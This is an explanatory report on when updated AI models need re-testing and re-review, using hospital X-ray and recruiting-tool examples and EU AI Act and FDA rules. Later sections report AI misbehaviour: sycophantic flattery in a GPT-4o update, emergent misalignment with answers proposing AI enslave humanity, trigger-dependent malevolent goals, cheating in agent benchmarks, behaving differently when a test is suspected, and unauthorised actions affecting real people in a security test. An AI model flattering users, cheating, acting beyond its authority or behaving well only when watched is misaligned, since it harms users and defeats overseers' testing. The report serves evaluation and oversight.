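A change record connects each change to the baseline assessment. For an update to the X-ray alarm, it might contain:

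| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Model A, version 4.1 to 4.2: new weights, same alarm threshold |
| Who changed it | The developer, with approval from the head of radiology |
| When and where | 3 March, 9 a.m., for all images |
| Why | To miss fewer patients without a drainage tube |
| What depends on it | The voting rule, the monitor's check for scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the order of the radiologists' queue |
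| Baseline results affected | Model A's missed and false alarms, the joint failure rate, the number of images sent to the fallback, the share of misses that radiologists catch |
| Baseline results unaffected | Model B's own error rates, because its software and inputs are the same |

Recording the exact time and the share of cases affected lets staff match a change to later complaints, which Anthropic struggled to do in 2025. Staff should give a reason for every result they list as unaffected, so that a reviewer can challenge it. Here, for example, somebody should confirm that the update didn't also replace image-processing software that both models use. The record should also list all changes since the baseline, because Schnurr warns that small updates can add up to a large one.

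If a test reveals an unannounced change, staff will have to mark some entries "unknown" until the supplier explains it. They can still record the last test with normal results and the first with unusual ones. The change probably happened between those two tests, so the images from that period are the ones to read again. At 10,000 images a year, that is up to about 190 images if the hospital tests weekly, and about 27 if it tests daily.

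## Testing how far the model's behaviour has moved

The change record lists the baseline results that an update may have affected, and the hospital then has to measure them again. Comparing the two versions' average accuracy on the same test can miss new errors, possibly in the cases that matter most, because the average can rise even when the new version gets some cases wrong that the old one got right.

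### Cases that the update breaks

Suppose the supplier updates the language model that writes up the alarm's findings. The hospital runs both versions on 10,000 old images with known findings, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. The counts behind those averages are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

The update corrects 250 of the old version's errors and introduces 150 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the new errors negative flips and divides them by all 10,000 cases to get the negative flip rate, which is 1.5% here. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) divide instead by the 9,500 cases that the old version got right, which gives 1.6%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction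 for NLP* (2022) also divides negative flips by the new version's total errors, 400 in this case. The result is 37.5%, the share of those errors that the hospital would have avoided by keeping the old version.

Real updates can break a larger share of what worked before. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive versions of small, openly available language models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Each old version had solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming problems, and its successor failed on 10 to 17 of those. Each update therefore broke at least 8% of the solutions.

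McNemar's test shows whether a gain could be luck. It ignores the cases on which both versions are right or both are wrong, and looks only at the 400 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The hospital would then expect 200 newly right cases, give or take about 10. It has 250, which is five standard deviations more. The test statistic is the square of that:

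χ² = (250 − 150)² / (250 + 150) = 25

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 25 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests, so the new version is more accurate on cases like these. But an update that corrected 450 cases and broke 350 would have the same one-point gain and would also pass easily, with χ² = 12.5. The hospital can't use this test to decide whether the corrected cases justify the broken ones.

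### Sorting the flips by severity and group

To find that out, someone has to read the 150 negative flips and grade how much harm each could do. The same person should grade the 250 corrected cases, preferably without knowing which version wrote which finding. The result might be:

| Possible harm | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent finding left out, or on the wrong side | 6 | 18 |
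| Error that delays treatment | 44 | 42 |
| Minor error | 200 | 90 |

The update fixes many minor errors, but it creates 18 urgent errors and removes only 6. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The hospital should probably reject this version despite its better average.

The hospital should make the same comparison for each group of patients. Suppose 1,000 of the images show children, and the update corrects 10 errors on these images but introduces 40 new ones. Accuracy for children falls by 3 points, while accuracy for adults rises by about 1.4 points. The hospital should choose the groups and the grades of harm before it looks at the results, because among 20 groups, one will usually look significantly worse by chance.

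Sheng and Lu found that reviewing only the cases the old version was unsure about works for some tasks but not others. On one multiple-choice test, a flipped case had lower confidence than an unflipped one in 74% to 84% of comparisons. On the programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, not much better than chance. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that even high-confidence cases can flip, for example when a model relies on a misleading association such as the drainage tube.

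*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains the new model under a limit on the negative flip rate. The limit can be zero, although in practice the training only approximates it. A hospital can also reduce negative flips by keeping the old version and sending it the riskiest cases, as Sheng and Lu tried with 10% of cases. This helps only if the repaired flips outnumber the new version's correct answers that the hospital gives up. Only one of the three examples they discuss produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

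### How much worse is acceptable

Some updates are meant to make a model cheaper or faster rather than more accurate, and the hospital may accept one as long as the new version doesn't perform much worse. The largest drop in performance it would accept is the non-inferiority margin, which it has to set before the test. In the Swedish mammography trial, the margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers.

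Suppose a faster version of X-ray model A is due, and the hospital will accept at most one extra missed patient per 100. It tests both versions on 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung. The new version finds 12 that the old one missed and misses 15 that the old one found, so it misses 3 more overall, or 0.3 points. If b patients are newly found and c newly missed among n, the standard error of the difference is:

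√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is about 0.52 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from 0.7 points better to 1.3 points worse, which goes past the margin, so the hospital can't accept the new version yet. McNemar's test would give χ² = 0.33, which is far from significant, but this doesn't prove that nothing got worse, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference even when one exists. With 4,000 patients and the same proportions, the interval would end at 0.8 points worse, and the version would pass.

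The margin should come from the original requirement. If the hospital can tolerate a miss rate of 6% for model A and the baseline was 5%, the margin can't exceed 1 percentage point. The hospital should also compare each new version with the baseline, not just with the previous version. Five updates that each raised the miss rate by 0.8 points could all pass a 1-point margin against the previous version, even though together they raised it from 5% to 9%.

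The hospital also needs a paired comparison of the two models together. In its earlier test of 1,000 patients, model A missed 50 and model B missed 60, including 14 that both missed. Suppose that after an update, model A catches 25 of the patients it had missed but misses 15 it had caught, so its misses fall to 40. If model B had missed 4 of those 25 and 9 of those 15, the number of patients missed by both models rises from 14 to 19.

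### Rare errors and random outputs

A test can easily be too small to catch the errors that matter most. If an update introduces a severe error that occurs once in 5,000 cases, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 14% chance of including no examples of it. By the 3/n rule, the hospital would need about 15,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Comparing two versions takes many more errors than that. Suppose the old version makes a severe error in 1 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 2 of 1,000, and the new version repeats half of the old one's severe errors. Then, per 1,000 cases, the new version adds 1.5 severe errors and fixes 0.5, so 2 cases change. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with McNemar's test, the hospital needs about 29 changed cases, which takes about 15,000 test cases. With 10,000, it would miss this doubling of severe errors about four times in ten.

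A more practical method is to collect severe cases on purpose, as the hospital did to measure its models' joint failures. The test then gives an error rate for patients with a collapsed lung, and the hospital can multiply that rate by how often such patients arrive. The hospital still needs ordinary images to count false alarms.

Language models add another complication because their answers often vary between runs. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time. If the hospital runs the same version twice, about 90 answers will go from right to wrong and about 90 from wrong to right. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making the model always choose the most probable next word. They also cite Cacioli's proposal to ask each question repeatedly, which suits a hospital whose model chooses words with some randomness in normal use.

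The hospital can first compare the old version with itself to learn how many answers flip by chance. It can then run each important case ten times on each version. If the number of right answers on a case falls from nine to three, the new version is probably worse at that case, while a fall from nine to eight means little. However, testing 10,000 images once is more useful than testing 1,000 images ten times, because repeated runs can't reveal a weakness on images that the test doesn't contain. Both versions should run on the same servers, so that an infrastructure fault isn't mistaken for a difference between them.

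### Which robustness tests to repeat

An accuracy test on ordinary cases covers only part of the baseline. The hospital should also know how the new version copes with five kinds of difficulty:

- unusual inputs, such as a child's X-ray
- corrupted inputs, such as a blurred or half-loaded image
- attacks, meaning deliberately altered inputs
- subgroups, meaning accuracy for each kind of patient
- refusals, meaning requests that a language model should decline but answers, or should answer but declines

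Repeating every test after every change would be slow. What changed suggests where to start:

| Change | Repeat first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | All five | Training can alter the response to any input |
| Compression | Corrupted inputs, subgroups, refusals | Less precise numbers can tip close decisions |
| New system prompt | Refusals, attacks | New instructions may conflict with old ones |
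| New tool or data source | Attacks, corrupted inputs | Outside text can contain hidden instructions, and data can arrive damaged |
| New filter or threshold | Subgroups, refusals | A limit that suits most patients may not suit all |
| New X-ray machine or patient group | Unusual and corrupted inputs, subgroups | The baseline may not have covered such images |

If the results of any of these tests get worse, or if the supplier won't explain what it changed, the hospital should run all five. The same applies when parts other than the main model change. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts negative flips query by query after someone replaces a retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to read. A new retriever can find better documents on average and still miss the one a particular question needs.

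An update can make a model less resistant to attack, even when its accuracy improves. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses "robustness negative flips". Rerunning a stored set of attacks won't find all of them. An attacker tunes each altered image to the weaknesses of one model, so images made for the old version may fail on the new one only because its weaknesses are different. Testers have to create new attacks against the new version, with as much time and skill as they spent on the old one.

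### Small changes with wide effects

The size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effects. Compression, for example, changes only the precision of a model's numbers. The hospital can work out which of the X-ray alarm's decisions this might change. If no score moves by more than 0.01, only images that scored within 0.01 of the threshold can cross it, and staff can check all of them. The effects on a language model can't be limited in this way, because one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. The statistical test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin can show that compression has changed a model's answers, but not whether they have become worse.

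Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write program code with security holes, and the models then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team calls this emergent misalignment. They first published the result in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

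Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* reports that the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

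Few suppliers would train a model on deliberately harmful code, so 20% isn't a forecast for ordinary updates. The results from the control groups are more useful to testers. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. What the model learned apparently depended on the code's context as well as the code itself. A reviewer who checks only whether each training example is technically correct could therefore miss the cause.

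A test can also miss the effect if it leaves out the prompt that triggers it. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a description of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the bad Terminator instead. The training data never stated those goals, so filtering it for suspicious content might not have helped.

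If a supplier fine-tunes the hospital's report-writing model to produce shorter findings, the hospital should test the findings and also ask questions unrelated to X-rays, include a few requests that the model ought to refuse, and vary details such as the date.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

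The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The standard tests of the combined version generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no number to support their doubts. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about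 24 hours.

The user trial was a weak check for this fault. It measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. A flattering model would tend to do well in both, so a larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The training and the trial shared a source of error, like two X-ray models that learned from the same images. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model against its written principles of behaviour.

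OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative. On its own, this policy could let any uneasy tester stop any update. A vague doubt is more useful if someone quickly turns it into a test. For sycophancy, testers could write 200 questions in which the user states a wrong opinion, put them to both versions, and count how often each agrees. If 10 answers improve and 40 get worse, McNemar's test gives χ² = 18, which is strong evidence that the new version is more sycophantic on these questions.

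### When the model suspects a test

All these comparisons assume that both versions behave in the test as they would in use. This assumption is safe for an X-ray classifier, which has no concept of a test, but less safe for recent language models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI reported this in December 2026 alongside its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

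Suppose two versions each misbehave in 2% of test runs, but the old one suspects a test in 10% of runs and the new one in 90%. If suspicion makes both behave perfectly, all the misbehaviour occurs in the other runs, so the old version misbehaves in about 2.2% of those and the new one in 20%. In ordinary work, where little looks like a test, the new version could misbehave nine times as often despite its equal score. If suspicion has no effect on behaviour, the two versions are equally likely to misbehave.

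So the hospital needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In a tentative experiment with a situation that tempts models to cheat, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
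| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version cheats less, by 23 points without the line and 46 with it. A benchmark that is easy to recognise would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was supposed to measure substantially improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

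Even developers and official testers can disagree about why models' behaviour has improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI security test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

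An update can make a model more aware that it is being tested, even if no one intended that. In March 2026 OpenAI described a stretch of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. Over that stretch, the share of alignment test runs in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Counting only such remarks can make awareness appear to fall when it has risen. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

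Some tools examine the model's internals instead. Using one, Anthropic found that awareness of a test influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Comparing two versions requires that estimate. A hospital can get a rough one by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, such as invented patient names, and comparing how each version's behaviour changes.

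It can also build the test from real work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all traditional tests. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour after release. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating* reports that when the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

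The hospital could do the same with last month's images and notes. But replaying old cases can't show how staff will use a new version differently, and it may miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would have occurred 2,500 times a week.

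## Deciding on re-review under product law

Tests can show how much a new version's behaviour has changed, but whoever is responsible still has to work out whether the law requires a new assessment. EU and US law both let a maker plan some changes in advance, and both require a new review for other important changes.

The clearest EU example comes from Schnurr's paper. A retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor has already carried out a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. The assessment covered only ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined list of skills. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so its rules for high-risk systems will apply to such tools from December 2027.

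### The EU test in four questions

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification, and Articles 25 and 43(4) set out the consequences. For a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use, they lead to four questions:

1. Did the provider, meaning the company legally responsible for the system, foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, it isn't a substantial modification.
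2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness, data and human oversight?
3. Does the change alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system?
4. If the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, who made the change? Whoever did is responsible for the new assessment.

Article 43(4), given in full on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires the new assessment even if the company using the modified system doesn't distribute it, so the retailer can't avoid one by keeping its changes in-house.

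The second question is the hardest, because almost any change to a learned model alters its accuracy a little. Under Article 3(23), a change counts if compliance "is affected". Recital 128 is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Taken literally, that could include a server upgrade that leaves every ranking the same. The European Commission takes a more relaxed view in its answers to common questions, saying that the evolution of an AI system has no legal consequences in principle unless it amounts to a substantial modification.

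The Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules gives a more useful test. As Schnurr explains, a modified product counts as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and if the hazard is different or the risk is higher. The guide isn't binding, but the AI Act's concept of substantial modification builds on the same body of product law. Suppose an update cuts the share of suitable candidates the hiring tool wrongly rejects from 10% to 7%. The tool's performance has changed, but the risk hasn't risen unless some group of applicants does worse.

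On the fourth question, the retailer, though a customer, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the retailer. Under the current rules, given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the vendor must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, added these details and made breaches punishable by fines. A vendor has no duty to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. That exception probably doesn't cover the vendor of a recruiting tool, which is high-risk from the start.

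A company can also become a provider without changing a model. Schnurr describes a company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its own software, sends it CVs with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. Because this gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company's status is less clear if HR staff rank candidates themselves and only use the chatbot to summarise CVs or compare qualifications.

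### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

A vendor that retrains its tool by hand once a year may not fit that description. But it may not need the exemption, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the first assessment foresaw or planned. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the assessment must be about those changes. If a vendor only had to say that it would update the model from time to time, it could release any version without assessing it.

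Schnurr's answer is that planned changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. Suppose the vendor's documentation allows retraining on two conditions. The tool may wrongly reject at most 10% of suitable candidates, and the rates for people over and under 50 may differ by at most 3 percentage points. One in five suitable candidates is over 50. The results are:

| Suitable candidates wrongly rejected | First assessment | After retraining |
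|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 8.8% | 11% |
| Under 50 | 7.8% | 6% |
| All | 8% | 7% |

The average has improved, but the gap between the groups has grown from 1 point to 5. The update is therefore outside the plan, and the vendor has to go on to the second and third questions. A plan with only the first condition would have allowed the update.

Vendors can also choose how much to cover in the first assessment. Testing the tool for office and warehouse jobs as well as shop jobs would cost the vendor more at the start. If the vendor tests it only for shop jobs, each customer that wants to use it more widely may have to do its own assessment, probably with less data and less knowledge of the model.

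### What a new assessment has to repeat

A substantially modified system is legally new, so it needs a full conformity assessment. Under the *Blue Guide*, however, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

This saves less work with a learned model than with most products. If the vendor replaces the language model inside the recruiting tool, it has to retest the tool's accuracy, the differences between groups, and its resistance to CVs with hidden instructions. It can probably keep earlier results showing that the software logs every ranking and lets a recruiter overrule it, if that code hasn't changed. But it should repeat any test of whether recruiters notice bad rankings, because the new model will make different mistakes. A change record like the hospital's, which explains why each unaffected result still holds,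 would help the vendor justify the tests it skipped.

Under Article 43(2), the provider of a recruiting tool carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products). If the retailer becomes the provider, it will therefore assess its own modification. Medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation, which often involves a notified body.

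### Changes to the recruiting tool

In Schnurr's main example, the retailer's personnel department starts using the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. Unless the first assessment anticipated all these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. If the video feature inferred employees' emotions, a new assessment wouldn't make it lawful, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

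Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. The wording of the Act supports some tentative answers:

| Change | Likely answer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its job vacancies | Probably substantial, since the vendor assessed it for entry-level shop jobs | How far a purpose can expand within one listed use |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Not substantial if planned and within limits | How large an unplanned shift between groups has to be |
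| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Not substantial if the vendor assessed those settings | Whether offering a setting counts as foreseeing its use |
| The vendor swaps the underlying model, and accuracy changes significantly | Probably substantial unless planned | Whether a plan can cover a model that doesn't exist yet |

Schnurr thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial, but finds expansion within a single use ambiguous. Hiring for all vacancies is still recruitment, but the third question concerns the purpose that the vendor assessed, which was narrower. A practical test is to compare the skills a new job needs with the vendor's list. A job stacking shelves at night may need the same skills as the shop jobs, while a finance director needs many that aren't on the list, and nobody has checked how well the tool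 judges those.

Data from recent applications may reflect the tool's own earlier choices, so retraining on it may be less routine than it looks. If the tool rarely shortlisted people over 50, the retailer will have hired few of them, and the next version will have few successful applicants over 50 to learn from. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops in systems that keep learning. A retraining plan that ignored this risk would be a weak basis for claiming the exemption.

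The effect of changing the settings depends on which ones the retailer changes. Suppose it lowers the cut-off from 70 points to 60, and the shortlist grows from 100 applicants to 250. The tool will wrongly reject fewer people, but recruiters will have more applications to read and may read them less carefully. Giving more weight to unbroken employment could do more harm, since it would lower the scores of people who had taken parental leave. The vendor could remove much of the doubt by stating the range of settings it tested and locking the rest.

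Replacing the model is the hardest change to call routine, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. A vendor can't test a future model, but its plan could specify the tests that any replacement must pass. Regulators might or might not accept that as planning. The supplier of the underlying model might also replace it without telling the vendor. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them on the information and technical access the vendor needs, and the vendor should insist that it include notice of model changes.

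The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, say that the May 2026 draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as an EU group has done for some changes to medical software. He also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products with a very similar definition. Under that draft, a software update is judged by whether it opens a new route for attackers or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. The retailer could apply the same reasoning to unfair rejections, and should write down its reasons whenever it decides a change isn't substantial.

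The distinction also matters for older systems, whose grace period ends with a significant design change. The Digital Omnibus extends the grace period to copies sold later if the vendor sold at least one unit of the same type and model before the rules applied. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### When the FDA requires a new submission

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software such as the hospital's X-ray alarm, but not recruiting tools. A device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. The 510(k) route is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for devices with the highest risk.

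The manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity usually doesn't need a new submission, nor does one that only returns the device to its cleared specification. The manufacturer probably needs a new submission if the change introduces a new risk of significant harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

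An improvement can therefore need a new submission too. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the X-ray alarm to miss fewer patients who have no drainage tube. It intends to change clinical performance, and the retraining could make the alarm worse for other patients. Without an approved predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer might need a new clearance for every such update. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* describes these plans as a way to avoid a new submission for each significant modification.

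### The three parts of a change control plan

The latest final guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates it to 18 August 2025. The guidance replaced a final version from December 2024, which had already broadened the title from machine learning to AI-enabled software, as Baumhardt notes in *Small Change* (2025).

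The manufacturer includes the plan in its 510(k), De Novo or PMA submission, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. For the X-ray alarm, the three parts might be:

- **Planned changes:** retrain the model up to twice a year on images from more hospitals and X-ray machines, keeping the same purpose and the same alarm threshold.
- **Method for developing, testing and releasing them:** use test patients who played no part in training. Release the new version only if it misses at most 1 more patient in 100 than the version the FDA reviewed, with 95% confidence, and raises false alarms on at most 2% of healthy patients.
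- **Impact assessment:** the new version may find more patients without drainage tubes, but it could miss others or raise more false alarms. List who could be harmed, and explain how the tests would reveal it.

The manufacturer can release a new version without another submission if it passes; otherwise, the old version stays in use. Training the alarm to find pneumonia as well would give it a new purpose and therefore require a new submission.

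Caption Guidance is an early example of AI software whose manufacturer used a change control plan to cover future modifications. The software guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart, and the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in February 2020.

The size of the test in the plan also matters. In the hospital's earlier comparison, the two versions gave different results for 27 of 1,000 patients. If updates keep changing results at that rate, a new version exactly as good as the old one would fail the 1-in-100 condition slightly more than half the time with 1,000 test patients, but only about 3% of the time with 4,000. A manufacturer that promised too small a test would often have to hold back good updates and might then be tempted to ask for looser limits.

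### Who decides, when and on what evidence

Under both regimes, the maker judges first whether a particular change falls within its plan. The bigger difference is in who has examined that plan beforehand:

| | EU AI Act, recruiting tool | FDA, X-ray alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the plan | The provider itself | The FDA |
| When | During the first conformity assessment | Before the FDA authorises the device |
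| On what evidence | Compliance with the high-risk requirements for the assessed purpose | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and a method for testing each change |
| A planned change | No new conformity assessment | No new submission |
| An important unplanned change | New conformity assessment by the provider, which may now be the customer | New submission by the manufacturer |

The FDA's approach is stronger on independent review. In the EU, a vendor of recruiting software can write a permissive plan, approve it and release updates under it before any outsider has read it. An authority may investigate later, but by then the tool could have rejected thousands of applicants. A medical device that needs a notified body gets a review closer to the FDA's.

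The AI Act covers more kinds of harm, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, and it makes customers responsible for substantial modifications they make. Neither system fully covers a hospital that links several products. A vendor can follow an approved plan exactly and still disrupt another vendor's alarm, as in Schnurr's example of the recalibrated risk score.

### Do broad plans let too much through?

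The main objection to change control plans is that a maker can get approval for one version and then sell later ones that no outsider has examined. Passing the planned tests may not be enough to show that a version is acceptable if the maker can try as often as it likes. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

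A good plan can prevent much of this by requiring the maker to choose one version using other data and then test only that version on patients reserved for the final test. It can also limit the number of attempts and require the maker to report failures. The FDA can ask for such conditions when it reviews a plan, but the recruiting vendor would have to impose them on itself.

A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the EU consider checking for this periodically, though he warns that the checks would add to the compliance burden. The burden should be modest if the maker already compares each new version with the one originally assessed. It would be greater for changes to settings, staffing and data sources, which makers and customers seldom test together.

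### Do narrow plans discourage safety fixes?

A strict approach can also cause harm by delaying improvements. Suppose 100 hospitals use the X-ray alarm, each sees 100 patients a year with a collapsed lung, and an update would cut the share the alarm misses from 5% to 2.5%. If a new review takes six months, the old version will miss about 125 patients whom the new one would have found. Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems, and argues that routine updates should generally not count. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, although he takes sole responsibility for the content.

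The EU's grace period strengthens the objection. A vendor can keep selling an old, biased recruiting tool without a conformity assessment if it leaves the tool alone, but may have to meet all the high-risk requirements if it redesigns the tool to be fairer. A fixed end date for every older system, like the one for public authorities, would remove this incentive to leave old tools unchanged.

The figure of 125 patients depends on the update working as expected. The hospital's earlier test of a new report-writing model shows why an update should be checked first. The new version performed better on average but added more urgent errors than it removed. The maker can also reduce the delay. If it expects to retrain the model, it can include retraining in its plan from the start, and the update then needs only the planned tests.

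Makers can plan what to do when they find a fault they didn't foresee. The X-ray alarm's plan could allow the manufacturer to return to the last assessed version, or to send a particular group of patients straight to a radiologist while the FDA reviews a permanent fix. Each hospital would have to confirm that it has enough radiologists for this. If a provider has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the AI Act, the Act requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. The recruiting vendor could switch off automatic ranking the same day and let people read the applications until the corrected tool has passed its new assessment.

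## Deciding on re-review at frontier AI developers

The company that supplies the hospital's report-writing model also reviews its updates, but for different dangers. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, mainly check whether a new version could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and whether it could escape its developer's control. A model that passes that review can still report a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body, so the hospital has to run its own tests.

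A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a new assessment. The maker of a recruiting tool can compare a change with the purpose for which it originally assessed the tool. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer needs other triggers.

### Five kinds of trigger

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the elements that developers' policies share. Five kinds of trigger can set that timing:

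| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Training has used four times as much computing as at the last assessment | A better method that needs little computing |
| Elapsed time | Six months have passed | A dangerous change in the first week |
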